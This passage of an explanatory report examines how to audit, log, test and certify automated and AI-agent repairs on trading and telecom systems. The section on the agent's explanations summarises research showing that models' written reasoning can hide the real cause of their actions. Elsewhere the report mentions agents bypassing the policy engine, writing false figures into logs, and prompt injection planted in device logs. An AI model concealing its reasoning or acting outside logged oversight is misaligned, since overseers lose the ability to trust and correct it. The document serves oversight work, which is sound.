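That choice may have been reasonable at first, but its value fell with every hour. An operator that can't predict how long a repair will take can set a deadline in advance for moving to the standby. Suppose the move takes two hours, and an hour of downtime does the same harm whenever it falls. The operator waits two hours and then starts the move. If the repair takes less than two hours, the operator has lost nothing by waiting. If it takes longer, the service is down for four hours, which is at most twice the shortest possible outage. This rule would cut a ten-hour outage by six hours.

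The calculation assumes that the standby works and that switching to it does no harm. Lost transactions, or brokers who can't connect to the backup site, would justify a later deadline. But the operator can estimate those harms in a rehearsal, when hope of an imminent recovery won't bias the estimate.

### Where fixed rules did better than people

A fixed rule has the clearest advantage over human judgement when harm grows within seconds and the action is brief. In 2010, nobody at CME could have studied the E-mini market and decided to pause it in time. At Knight, people had 45 minutes and still did worse than a simple limit would have. In both cases, software needed only to detect a price or a total that was plainly outside the normal range, not to identify the cause.

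The rules in force in August 2015 did less well because they examined each security separately, although the trouble was market-wide. An operator can reduce this problem by changing how a rule works when many devices or securities trigger it together. The exchanges kept the pauses but changed how trading resumed. AT&T's protect mode also failed at the stage of resuming service.

People hesitated most over failover, which can't be decided from a single measurement. Software can check whether a price is inside its band, but staff at T2 had to work out what had failed, and CME had to guess how long a repair would take. Fully automatic failover suits equipment inside one site, such as Tokyo's storage devices, where the standby holds the same data and customers don't have to reconnect. A person should probably decide whether to move operations between cities, and should have a deadline for deciding.

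### Why the rules are simple and public

A halt costs some traders money, so they need to know that the exchange didn't time it to help someone else. They can check this if the exchange publishes its formula for when trading stops. Publishing the formula also lets firms plan. If they know trading will stop at $95, they can program their software accordingly.

Separate venues also have to act together. If one exchange paused a share and the others kept trading it, orders would move to those exchanges. According to the Federal Register, limit up-limit down allows a venue to calculate the price limits itself if the central data service is late in sending them. This works because every venue applies the same arithmetic to the same reference price, whereas two copies of a language model might give different answers.

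Simple rules are also easier to correct. The exchanges could count the pauses at 9:45 a.m., trace them to the narrowing of the limits and propose a change for public comment. When the plan became permanent, they agreed to publish quarterly statistics and a yearly assessment. A model that weighed hundreds of signals would make it harder to tell which one had caused a needless pause.

Publishing a price limit can help to cause a halt, because traders who see the price nearing the limit may rush to sell before trading stops. Regulators don't require every limit to be public. Brokers must have limits, but they set many of the numbers themselves and keep them private. This secrecy is less of a problem, because a broker that blocks its own orders mostly affects itself and its customers.

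### AI agents in financial operations

Financial supervisors began to address AI agents directly in late 2025. In November, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on the risks of AI, including agents. The authority would expect financial institutions to keep an inventory of their AI systems and to match controls, such as human oversight, to the risk of each use.

FINRA, which oversees US brokers, warned in its 2026 oversight report that agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority their users intended, or take so many steps that nobody can trace the result. It suggested that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access, record its actions, restrict what it can do and decide where a person should be in the loop. Neither document specifies which corrective actions an agent may take on a trading or payment system. A firm must still work that out under its existing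 duties, which in the EU include those under the Digital Operational Resilience Act.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that if many firms rely on similar AI models, they may take similar positions and react in the same way under stress. The committee was writing about financial decisions, but the same danger would apply to repairs if several payment systems used one supplier's agent.

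Central bank researchers have begun to test agents in simulations. In 2025, Aldasoro and Desai, economists at the Bank for International Settlements and the Bank of Canada, had a language model manage a bank's cash in a simplified, simulated payment system. The model kept money in reserve and put urgent payments first. This is promising for routine work, but the model only decided when to send payments and did not repair the system that settles them.

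No exchange, central bank or payment operator appears to have disclosed an AI agent that takes corrective action on a core trading or settlement system. This is weak evidence that none exists, because these institutions publish little about their daily operations. Without such disclosures, outsiders have no record of successes and failures from which to judge such an agent.

An agent could help without having that power. From 8:01 a.m. on the day of its losses, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that named the router and contained the error "Power Peg disabled". The market opened at 9:30, and nobody acted on the emails, which Knight hadn't designed as alerts. An agent that read them and telephoned an engineer could have given Knight more than an hour to find the missed server, and a false alarm would have meant only an unnecessary phone call. A conventional alert for the same error would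 also have worked, if someone had thought to write one.

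## What must be recorded about each automated action?

The software must record, as it acts, what data it received, what it decided and under which rule, what it changed, what happened next, and who had authorised the action. An investigator will want this information if the action causes harm, and much of the evidence would otherwise soon disappear, because counters reset, engineers overwrite old configurations and operators replace their models.

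### A record of one traffic move

The table shows an invented record for the line card example, in which an AI agent moves 40 gigabits a second of traffic off a failing link.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trigger | 2% packet loss on card 3 of router A, from 02:59:02 to 03:00:02 |
| Raw telemetry | All counter readings from both ends of the link, the optical signal and the queue lengths |
| Network state | Second route at 45 gigabits a second, no planned maintenance, no other repair under way nearby |
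| Versions | The exact model release, version 12 of the agent's instructions, version 31 of the policy |
| Options rejected | Restart the card (cuts off its other ports), wait for an engineer |
| Authorisation | Rule 7 allows the move without approval if the second route stays below 90. The head of transport operations signed the rule on 4 June |
| Exact command | Set the metric of link A–B to 1,000 |
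| State before and after | Metric 10, then 1,000. Second route at 45, then 85 |
| Verification | At 03:01:12, separate software finds no loss on either route |
| Rollback | Set the metric back to 10 (not needed). Repair ticket 5512 is open |

The raw readings are necessary because a summary may repeat the mistake under investigation. If the record contains only "line card faulty", nobody can discover later that the neighbouring router was dropping the packets. The version numbers are needed so that an investigator does not judge a March action by a rule the operator wrote in June.

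The log must record the complete command, including the details that determine its effect. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that a draft IETF standard on agents' permissions requires a log of the action an agent requested, but not of such details as the recipient of an email. A router's log could similarly record "change metric" without the link or the new value.

Records of authorisation must be similarly precise. In a hypothetical example from Zhao, a firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent emails a document to a press address after someone clicks a confirmation in the chat window. The agent's log contains the click, but the server that issues permissions has none for that recipient and document. The click proves only that the chat window registered a confirmation under the user's account. An engineer's approval of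 "drain link" has the same weakness, since several commands fit that description. The operator should store the approval with the full command so that an investigator can compare what the engineer approved with what ran, although this still can't show what the engineer understood.

Smith and Palin require many of these fields in their draft scheme for routers, including the full prompt and response and the state before and after. Their minimum list for each action omits the model and policy versions, and it includes whether a person approved the action but not who approved it. The draft also covers cases where the software does nothing, which operators could easily overlook. It requires the software to log every detection decision in enough detail for a person to see why it did or didn't treat a reading as a fault. Without those entries, there would be no record of a fault that the software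 dismissed.

### Why the clocks must agree

Suppose the policy engine's log shows the traffic move at 03:00:12, and a router's log shows packet loss on the second route from 03:00:10. The loss seems to have started before the move. But if the router's clock is three seconds slow, the loss really started at 03:00:13, and the move may have caused it.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... supplementing Regulation (EU) No 600/2014* (2025) limits such errors by requiring exchanges and trading firms to keep their clocks close to Coordinated Universal Time, the international reference. The clock requirements have applied since 2 March 2026.

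| Activity | Largest permitted error | Unit of the timestamp |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange systems that respond within a millisecond, and high-frequency trading firms | 100 microseconds | 0.1 microseconds or finer |
| Slower exchange systems | 1 millisecond | 1 millisecond or finer |
| Voice trading | 1 second | 1 second or finer |

The smallest unit of time recorded is a thousand times smaller than the permitted clock error. The extra digits help preserve the sequence of events on one machine, which may receive thousands of orders a second, but they don't help an investigator compare events on two machines. If one clock is 100 microseconds fast and another is 100 microseconds slow, two events less than 200 microseconds apart can appear in the wrong order.

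Exchanges and trading firms must also know exactly where their systems apply a timestamp, show that this point stays the same, and review the arrangement at least once a year. Network repairs rarely need microsecond precision, but the operator still has to decide whether the "time of the change" is when the agent proposed the command, when the policy engine sent it or when the router applied it. These times may be several seconds apart.

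### A hash chain with three entries

An operator, an employee or an intruder might want to alter a log after an incident. A tamper-evident log lets others detect the change, though it doesn't prevent it.

Most designs use a hash function, which turns any text into a short code of fixed length. The same text always gives the same code, and nobody knows a practical way to change the text without changing the code. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system in which each entry has a number, the previous entry's hash, and its own hash, which the software calculates from that number, the previous hash and the entry's contents.

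The chain below records a less successful traffic move, in which the second route exceeded its 90-gigabit limit. The four-character codes are invented, and real ones are much longer.

| Entry | Contents | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Metric changed from 10 to 1,000 | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Second route at 93 gigabits a second | 7c1e | b804 |
| 3 | Metric restored to 10 | b804 | 29fa |

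Suppose an employee changes the 93 to 85 to hide the overload. Entry 2 now gives a different hash, say 51d3. If the employee replaces entry 2's stored hash with 51d3, it no longer matches the b804 in entry 3. Changing entry 3 to match changes that entry's hash too, so the chain no longer ends in 29fa.

An auditor who received the hash 29fa on the night of the incident will notice the tampering. Without an outside copy of that hash, the employee can rebuild the chain from entry 2 onwards, or simply delete entry 3, and the log will still pass every check. The system in *aiAuthZ* therefore lets the operator copy the latest hash to outside storage that nobody can overwrite. If the operator does this once an hour, someone with full control of the log can still rewrite up to an hour of entries.

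Who holds the copy also matters. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that a log kept in the operator's own systems may reveal tampering but still requires outsiders to trust the operator. *Mandato* (2026) proposes sealing a summary of the log at regular intervals, with a timestamp from an outside service.

### Checking one entry among millions

An auditor checking entry 2 of a million-entry chain against the final hash has to recalculate every hash after it. A Merkle tree avoids most of this work. The software hashes each entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats until only one hash, the root, remains.

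With eight entries, an auditor who wants to check entry 3 needs four things besides the method:

- entry 3 itself
- the hash of entry 4
- the combined hash of entries 1 and 2
- the combined hash of entries 5 to 8

The auditor hashes entry 3, combines the result with the hash of entry 4, and continues up the tree. If the final hash matches a root the auditor already holds, entry 3 hasn't changed. Doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof, so a log of eight entries requires three hashes and a log of a million requires about 20. *Right to History* (2026) cites work by Crosby and Wallach in which a proof for a log of 80 million events took only 3 kilobytes.

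An operator can therefore show a regulator one action without handing over the rest of the log. A similar proof can show that today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order.

### Events that never reach the log

A hash chain or Merkle tree can't show that every event was logged, or that an entry was true when the software wrote it. If an agent uses a router's password to change a setting directly, the log may contain no record of the change and still pass every check. If the agent writes that a route carries 85 gigabits per second when it carries 97, the chain will preserve the false figure.

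*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a system that combines hash chains, Merkle trees and a blockchain to protect the events that reach its recorder. The paper explicitly excludes completeness, the guarantee that every event reaches the recorder, from its goals. *Mandato* claims that auditors can verify completeness without trusting the operator. This is plausible for decisions made by the system's own policy engine, because removing the record of one breaks the chain, but the engine can't log actions that bypass it.

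Sending every command through the policy engine makes unrecorded actions less likely. If routers accept changes only from the engine, and the engine writes a log entry before it sends each command, the agent can't act through that path without leaving a record. The engine should write a second entry when the router responds, so that an investigator who finds only the first knows something failed halfway.

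The router can also send its own log of configuration changes to a server that neither the agent nor the engine can alter. An auditor checks each of the two logs against the other.

| Policy engine's log | Router's log | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Change | Same change | The command arrived as recorded |
| Change | Nothing | The command never arrived, the engine's entry is false, or the router's log is incomplete |
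| Nothing | Change | Someone bypassed the engine, perhaps an engineer in an emergency |
| Nothing | Nothing | No change took place, or neither log captured it |

The last row shows why two logs only narrow the gap. Both can also contain the same error, for example if they record the second route's load from the same broken counter.

Zhao sets out how to judge a claim when the records are imperfect. Suppose an operator claims that none of its traffic moves in March pushed a route above 90 gigabits a second. A single reliable record of a move that pushed a route to 93 contradicts the claim, even if other records are missing. The auditor can support the claim only with evidence that the logs captured every move and that each one stayed within the limit. If a server failure destroyed an hour of router logs and the auditor has found no violation, the claim remains undecidable, and the operator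 can't treat "no violations found" as proof that there were none.

The operator must also decide what happens when the log fails. Smith and Palin would stop all repairs if the agent can't write to its audit trail. This prevents unrecorded actions, but a large outage may take down the log server when the network needs repairs. For urgent and limited actions, such as a disconnected base station releasing its phones, the equipment could store the record locally and send it later.

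### Why a replay may give another answer

An investigator who replays an agent's decision to restart the card may see the agent move the traffic instead, because a language model chooses its words partly at random. Turning off the random selection helps, but small differences in the order in which the hardware does its arithmetic can still change which word the model picks when two are almost equally likely. The supplier may also have updated or withdrawn the model.

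To make a replay useful, the operator has to store everything that reached the model, in order:

- the full instructions and prompt
- any manuals or tickets that the agent retrieved
- the result of every command it ran
- the model's exact version and settings, including any random seed
- each complete response

During a replay, the agent's tools should return the stored results rather than contact the live network, where the agent might repeat the harmful change. If the agent requests a reading it didn't take the first time, the replay has to stop because there is no stored result to return.

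These records allow two kinds of replay. An investigator can rerun the policy engine on the model's original response, with the same rules and network state. The engine is conventional software, so it should reach the same decision, and a different result points to a fault in the engine or a gap in the records. The investigator can also run the model many times to see how often it chooses to restart the card, though this won't explain why it did so on the night. If it chooses a restart in 70 of 100 runs, the original choice was not unusual. If it does so only once, the restart may have been a rare choice that testing would probably have missed.

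### Whether to believe the agent's explanation

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but experiments show that this text can leave out the real cause of an agent's action.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A for new questions, even when it was wrong, and justified the choice without mentioning the pattern. Biases of this kind lowered accuracy by as much as 36%. In 2025, Anthropic researchers put hints to the answer into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time on average, compared with 39% for DeepSeek's R1. Both models are now old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

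Newer models can be harder to monitor. In September 2026, OpenAI reported reduced monitorability in its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, meaning that a reader is less able to tell from the model's reasoning what it is doing. An operator that switches to a more capable model should therefore check again how much its written reasoning reveals.

The reasoning is still worth storing, because it may reveal a misread log entry or a mistaken assumption that an investigator can check. But the investigator should treat it as a theory and test it by replay. If the agent wrote that it had moved the traffic because of packet loss on the card, the investigator can set the loss to zero in the stored readings and run the model again several times. If the model moves the traffic just as often, packet loss probably wasn't the reason.

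The same caution applies to the "options rejected" field, because an agent can write a convincing list of alternatives after it has made its choice. Refusals by the policy engine are better evidence, since the engine records each one as it happens.

### TM Forum's audit designs

Three TM Forum projects from 2026 include audit records, and teams demonstrated all three at the association's June event.

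TM Forum's *The Essential Framework for Telecom Agentic AI* (2026) describes agents that handle customers' requests, such as buying more data for a family plan. Its controls would also suit agents that handle network faults, which it doesn't cover. A policy engine checks every tool call, and only one component holds the credentials for the billing system. The audit trail records the agent, the tool, a hash of the parameters, the decision, the policy version and the time. TM Forum's summary of the project also lists the outcome.

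Recording only a hash of a command's parameters protects customers' details but makes an investigation harder, because an investigator can check a suspected command against the hash but can't recover an unknown one from it. For network repairs, the operator would also need to keep the full command, perhaps encrypted.

The second project connects agents from different vendors. According to TM Forum, an immutable log attributes every exchange to the agent that acted, and the operator can replay it. This would help when one vendor's agent diagnoses a fault and another's repairs it. But a log of the agents' exchanges doesn't establish what the routers did, so an auditor would still need the device logs.

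The third project has the broadest aim, to verify who is acting, what they are allowed to do and what happened. TM Forum reports that the project's demonstration checked identities, enforced policy and generated evidence from end to end.

| Project | Demonstrated | Proposed or estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Customer operations | Four types of customer request, with no unauthorised changes to the billing system | A standard way for software components to declare what agents may do with them, and large cost savings |
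| Agents from several vendors | Fault management, complaint handling and setting up services for businesses | Up to 90% less work on diagnosing faults across domains |
| Zero-trust agents | Identity checks, policy enforcement and evidence generation | Three governance documents and three new software components |

The demonstrations show that the designs can produce records, but not that the records would survive an attack or a major outage. The customer operations white paper lists the basis for each of its figures, and none of the figures measures the audit trail. In a more convincing test, an outside team would delete entries, forge others and bypass the policy engine, then count how many of these actions an auditor detected.

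### Storage, privacy and attackers

Storing all the raw telemetry is expensive. If an operator reads the counters on 10,000 routers every five seconds and each reading is one kilobyte, the telemetry comes to about 173 gigabytes a day, or 63 terabytes a year. Records of the actions need much less space. A thousand actions a day at one megabyte each, including prompts and configurations, come to about 365 gigabytes a year.

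An operator could keep all readings for a few days and permanently save those from just before and after each action. The saved period has to be long enough to show slow damage, and engineers should be able to extend it as soon as they suspect a problem. Smith and Palin recommend keeping records of faults and repairs for at least a year by default. Legal duties may require longer.

Logs can also contain phone numbers, locations and customers' complaints. An operator may have to delete such data, but deleting an entry breaks the hash chain. The system in *aiAuthZ* avoids this by encrypting the sensitive part of each entry and calculating the chain's hashes from other information, including a hash of the original content. The operator can later erase the encrypted part without breaking the chain, and the log still shows that a decision was made and what the outcome was.

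TM Forum's customer operations project replaces phone and account numbers with hashes, which its white paper describes as irreversible. That is true only while the salt, an extra value that the software mixes into each hash, remains secret. Someone who has the salt could try all ten billion possible ten-digit phone numbers in ten seconds on a computer that calculates a billion hashes a second.

A detailed action log is useful to an attacker because it shows which links have little spare capacity, which faults trigger a repair and which actions run without approval. Someone who knows that the software reroutes traffic at 2% packet loss could cause that loss to overload the alternate route. The configurations in the log may also contain passwords, so the software should remove any passwords before storing the configurations.

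The agent should be able to add entries but not delete them, and it should see old entries only when it needs them. Reading old entries can also be dangerous. Smith and Palin warn that an attacker could plant text in a device's log messages to influence the model's reasoning. If the operator later gives those messages to an agent as examples of past faults, the planted text could affect repairs months after the attack.

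## How can an auditor test whether the system should keep its authority?

A complete log shows only what the software did in the conditions it has run in. Before 1 August 2012, a complete log of Knight Capital's order router would have contained no sign of trouble, because the abandoned Power Peg feature hadn't run for years. To decide whether software should go on acting without approval, an auditor also has to test it in unfamiliar conditions and check actions that nobody has questioned.

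### Shadow mode and replay

In shadow mode, the software receives live readings and records the action it would take, but can't carry it out. Engineers repair the faults as usual. They shouldn't see the software's proposals, because they might copy them.

Suppose the network has 1,000 faults in three months, and the software proposes the same repair as the engineers for 900 of them. Its accuracy could be higher or lower than 90%, because both may have been wrong in some of the 900 cases and the software may have been right in some of the other 100. To estimate it, reviewers can examine every disagreement and a sample of the agreements without knowing who proposed which repair. They should also count how often the software proposed repairing healthy equipment.

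Shadow mode tests the software's decisions but not their consequences. If the software proposes moving traffic and the engineer restarts the card instead, nobody finds out what the move would have done. Shadow mode also doesn't show how the software would respond to its own mistakes, because only the engineer's repair changes the network.

An auditor can replay recordings of past incidents to test in a week how the software responds to outages that happen once in ten years. If the software uses a language model, the auditor needs to replay each incident many times.

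A recording can't show the effect of a new action, however, so if the software moves traffic that the engineers left alone, the auditor has to continue the test on a digital twin. The software may also have the answer already. A newer model may have been trained on AWS's published account of the October 2025 outage, and the operator's old tickets may describe the repair. The auditor can therefore choose unpublished incidents that happened after the model was trained, hide the tickets, and change details such as which router failed.

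### Breaking things on purpose

Replay covers only failures that have already happened. To test others, the auditor can use fault injection, which means deliberately breaking something, as SREGym does. An operator can do this on a test network with its own routers and settings.

An auditor learns the most from test faults for which the usual repair is wrong. For example, a false counter reading might make a healthy line card look faulty, or the second route might fill up just after the software has checked its capacity. Some test faults should have no safe automatic repair, so that the auditor can see whether the software calls an engineer.

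A laboratory with five routers can't reproduce 90 routers disconnecting together, as happened at Optus. Tests on the live network are more realistic but put customers at risk. They should start on equipment that serves few people and carries no emergency calls, with an engineer ready to remove the test fault.

The auditor should also test the kill switch and rollback in drills. Someone from the ordinary night shift could trigger the switch while the software is halfway through a repair. The auditor then measures how long commands keep reaching the routers, lists the unfinished changes, and checks that disconnected base stations still release the phones connected to them. In a rollback drill, the auditor should measure the time until customers have service again. At least one drill should take place with the main network unavailable, as it was in Facebook's 2021 outage.

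### Reviewing actions that seemed to work

An auditor who investigates only failures will miss mistakes that nobody noticed. For example, if the software moves traffic off a healthy card and the second route has enough capacity, no customer complains and the log records a success. Checking a random sample of all actions can uncover such mistakes.

For example, an operator's software takes 10,000 actions in a month, and 20 of them cause incidents that engineers investigate. An auditor reviews 300 of the other 9,980 at random and finds that six were wrong. That 2% error rate suggests about 200 unnoticed wrong actions. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70 to 430, but even the lower figure is several times the number that engineers investigated.

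A simple random sample may miss the most dangerous actions. If 9,900 of 10,000 actions are port restarts, a sample of 300 will include only about three other actions. The auditor could review every core failover and sample both the restarts and the alarms the software didn't respond to.

### What the measures can hide

| Measure | What it counts | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong-action rate | Wrong actions as a share of all actions | Thousands of easy restarts can hide failures in harder repairs |
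| Harm per wrong action | Average customer-minutes lost | The average leaves out a disaster that hasn't happened yet |
| Rollback success | Share of rollbacks that restore service | Some operators may count restored settings as restored service |
| Near misses | Wrong actions that a safeguard stopped or that happened to do no harm | A rise may come from better detection, and a fall from staff who have stopped reporting |
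| Human overrides | Actions that engineers refuse or reverse | The rate is low when nobody looks |
| Missed escalations | Faults the software should have passed to a person but didn't | Software that passes every fault to a person gets a perfect score |

The auditor can check some measures against others, such as the override rate against the random sample. If engineers reversed only ten of the month's 10,000 actions, the override rate was 0.1%. If the random sample suggests that about 200 actions were wrong, the engineers caught roughly one in 20 of them at best, so the low override rate doesn't show that the system was accurate.

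Operators publish benefits more often than error rates. According to TM Forum's *Telcos spell out importance of collaboration and metrics*, operators accept that trust in Level 4 requires evidence, such as shorter repair times. TM Forum describes a project on trust in Level 4 which reports that the Indonesian operator Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison cut repair times by 20% and incidents by 19%. The project gives no figures for wrong actions or failed rollbacks. Average repair times can fall even while the software makes more mistakes, if it also fixes many easy faults quickly.

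### What a clean record proves

A short calculation gives the 3/n limit that also applies to Malik's count of zero critical incidents. If each action has an independent chance p of being wrong, the chance that n actions in a row are all right is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

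A record of 3,000 actions with no mistakes supports a claim that the wrong-action rate is below 1 in 1,000, and a record of 30,000 supports a claim that it is below 1 in 10,000. If one of the 3,000 is wrong, the operator can claim only that the rate is below about 1 in 630. Supporting the original claim would then take about 4,700 actions in total, with no further mistakes. Drills provide much weaker evidence because there are so few of them. A rollback that has worked in all 20 drills could still fail about one time in seven.

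The calculation also assumes that someone would have recognised every wrong action. If reviewers notice only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n.

A clean record can also come from luck. If 20 suppliers each sell software that is wrong once in 1,000 actions, each has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 actions without a mistake. On average, one of the 20 will have a perfect record. The same problem arises when an operator restarts its count after every failure and then reports its longest clean run.

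Correlated faults weaken the evidence further. For example, the 3,000 actions might be restarts after 30 power cuts, with 100 restarts each time. If the restarts after any one power cut are either all right or all wrong, the operator has only 30 independent trials, and the upper bound is nearly 10%. Real faults usually fall between full independence and this extreme, so the auditor should count separate incidents as well as actions.

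An auditor can learn little about rare, large outages from even a long record. If one action in 50,000 causes a national outage, the software has a better than even chance of completing 30,000 actions without one. Such outages also tend to need unusual conditions, like the timing behind the AWS failure, and a record of ordinary days contains few of them. Fault injection can create some of these conditions, but only those that someone thought to test.

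### What a Level 4 validation examines

The *ANLAV Report* (2025) on the Philippine operator Globe shows how TM Forum's validation service works. The assessment covers fault management in the radio network and has eight questions, such as whether the system can predict faults, locate them and choose a repair. Globe gave itself a score of 3.41, which the forum's reviewer lowered to 3.23 in the first review cycle. Globe therefore didn't reach Level 4, but the method is the same for operators that do.

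The reviewer challenged Globe's claim to the top mark for turning business goals into repair targets, because its evidence showed only automated tickets and work orders. The reviewer also gave a lower mark in one category of fault identification because the system seemed to rely on fixed rules about the network's layout, not a model that learns. That mark depends on the type of technology, and fixed rules may be just as accurate.

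Globe supplied the evidence itself, largely as screenshots and diagrams, and chose one type of fault to represent each of four categories. For security it chose expired keys, although its list of 63,054 faults from January to October 2025 included 994 unauthorised access attempts and no expired keys. External power supply failures made up 68% of the list. The reviewer accepted the top mark for carrying out repairs in that category but noted that a concrete example would be helpful.

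Carrying out repairs counts for only 5% of the score, and its top option requires just that the system "can automatically execute instructions". None of the eight questions covers how often the actions are wrong or whether the rollback and kill switch work. The score is useful for measuring how much of the work the software does, but it doesn't establish that the software does it safely.

The questionnaire for core networks, which China Mobile (2025) used to assess its network in Guangdong province, goes further. It includes testing a repair beforehand and checking the service afterwards. It also requires software to cover at least 95% of faults, with an average monthly accuracy above 90%, to earn the top mark for locating them. In a network with 1,000 faults a month, the software could diagnose 950 automatically, get almost 95 of those wrong and still earn the top mark. That error rate may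 be acceptable when people confirm and carry out each repair, as they did in Guangdong, but it could be dangerous if the software acted on every diagnosis.

Testing on live networks has begun to supplement the questionnaires. *TM Forum and CAICT partner to enable live validation of autonomous network* (Weekly Voice, 2026) announces that CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, will test operators' networks against TM Forum's levels. The tests will measure performance and business impact, but the announcement doesn't mention deliberately causing failures. GSMA, a trade association for mobile operators, and the AI company NetoAI have built a standard test environment for telecom agents (GSMA, 2026). Either scheme could add fault injection.

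### The debate over certification

According to NGMN, the industry agrees on many safeguards, including narrow access permissions, simulation before deployment, monitoring and audit logs. It hasn't agreed on how to measure whether an autonomous network is trustworthy, or how to certify one. Proposals include "AI performance indicators" and a kind of driving licence for agents.

NGMN also finds no detailed framework for managing an agent from its introduction onwards that includes common performance measures, certification tests and rules for giving the agent more responsibility. It says a TM Forum project touches on sandbox tests and gradual changes in behaviour, but other standards bodies have said little on the subject.

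A weakness of the licence idea is that an agent may be running a different model the morning after it passes its test, whereas a driver will probably drive much the same way. It is also unsettled whether agents should keep learning on the live network, and NGMN notes that self-modification makes them harder to verify and control.

### Which changes should reopen an approval

A new model version should always reopen an approval, even if the supplier reports better test results. The old version performed the 3,000 clean actions, so the count for the new one starts at zero. The operator can repeat the replays and injected faults within days, then run the new version in shadow mode while the old one remains in operation. This requires a contract that stops the supplier from changing the model without notice.

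New tools increase the harm an agent can do. An agent that has only read counters has no record of making repairs, even if its diagnoses are accurate. A tool may also be dangerous only when used with another, so the auditor has to test the whole set together.

Changes to the network's layout are harder to judge, because operators add equipment every week. One new base station hardly affects a rule about moving traffic between routers, but removing the second route, or sending two supposedly separate routes through the same building, invalidates it. The approval should therefore list the assumptions it depends on, and software can check them after each change.

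An agent that keeps learning may need a new approval after every incident. AIR, for example, writes a new rule each time it detects harm. To avoid repeated approvals, the operator could freeze the approved version, collect the proposed rules and test them together before releasing the next version. The operator may have to release an urgent security fix before finishing all these tests, but the agent can work under human approval until they are complete.

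By contrast, under TM Forum's general terms for conformance certificates, certification is permanent, and the company decides whether to recertify after a change. The terms refer to TM Forum's standards for processes, information and software interfaces, and may not apply to Level 4 validations. Permanent certification would suit a fixed interface much better than an agent whose model changes several times a year.

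### How independent the auditor must be

Operators have reasons to overrate themselves. In TM Forum's *Telco industry further standardizes autonomous network assessment*, Qian Bing, a research and development director at China Telecom, predicts that without external review every operator would rate itself at Level 4 by 2025.

An auditor who is independent of the operator also needs evidence that doesn't come from the vendor. The first Level 4 validation went to energy-saving software that Ericsson makes and supplies to the Danish operator TDC NET under a managed service contract. TM Forum verified the result, but when a vendor helps run the network, the same people may produce both the operator's and the vendor's records.

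Assessors can have commercial ties too. TM Forum requires people who conduct assessments and submit them for validation to complete its training. In June 2025 it reported that 13 member companies had taken the training, including IBM, which also advises operators on autonomous networks.

An auditor should have no part in building, selling or running the system, and the fee shouldn't depend on the result. The auditor should also choose the sample and the injected faults, and keep them secret until the test. Under TM Forum's general conformance terms, the company being assessed helps choose which parts to reassess and can decide not to publish the result. If operators had the same control over safety audits, the public would see mostly passes. The auditor also needs direct access to the routers' logs. An agent shouldn't be graded with a language model from the same supplier, because both models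 may make the same mistakes.

Telecom vendors already accept some outside audits. GSMA's *Network Equipment Security Assurance Summary Audit Report* (2025) records that the security company atsec spent five days in May 2025 auditing security in Ericsson's product development process. The audit did not cover autonomous repairs. Five days would be enough for some replays and drills, but a shadow trial can take months, so an auditor of a repair agent would need continuing access.

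## Who is responsible, and what does the law require?

Software can't be punished, so responsibility for a wrong automated action falls on companies and people, usually several of them. Suppose an AI agent moves 40 gigabits a second of traffic off the faulty line card at three in the morning. A broken counter hides the true load on the second route, and the added traffic overloads it. For 40 minutes, 50,000 customers have no service, and some can't call an ambulance. The table lists what each party controlled and a finding that would count against it.

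| Party | What it controlled | A finding against it |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The choice of system and the limits on it | It never tested the agent with a false reading |
| Network vendor | The agent's software and the policy engine | The engine lacked a cross-check that the contract required |
| Model provider | The language model | It replaced the model without the notice it had promised |
| Engineer on duty | The button that reverses the move | The engineer saw a clear alert and ignored it for half an hour |
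| Executive in charge | The rule that allowed the move, and the staffing | Staff had warned the executive about the counter |

The operator answers first to customers and the regulator, because it provides the service. It can then try to recover its losses from the vendor, which can in turn do the same with the model provider. Software contracts commonly cap such claims, often at about a year's fees, so the operator bears most of the cost of a large outage.

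People who suffer physical harm may also be able to claim under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026 and counts software as a product. Someone injured because an emergency call failed could claim against the software's maker without proving negligence, but would still have to prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused the injury. The directive doesn't cover a business's lost income.

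Responsibility is harder to trace when one vendor's agent diagnoses a fault and another's repairs it. TeckNexus' *AI Agents Solved Telecom's Automation Problem*, a trade commentary, suggests that most of the industry can't yet say who signs off on a decision that three agents produced across two vendors' systems. An operator could settle this in advance by naming one owner for each type of action, however many agents take part. Nokia and Google Cloud avoid the question for now by having a person approve every repair their agents propose. That makes it clear who approved the repair, but that person may have had little control over the decision.

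### Elish's moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that blame for an accident tends to fall on the nearest human, even when that person had limited control over the automated system. Elish compares the human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

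One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but the light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot had disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions they had hardly practised. Human error was a large part of the public explanation in both cases.

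A later criminal case partly fits the pattern. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while driving itself. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She bore some fault because she had been looking away from the road. But Uber disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, and it had left her alone with the dull task of monitoring that software.

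An approval button can put an engineer in a similar position. The log will record the engineer's name beside the command, but not that the engineer had two minutes to decide and saw only the agent's summary.

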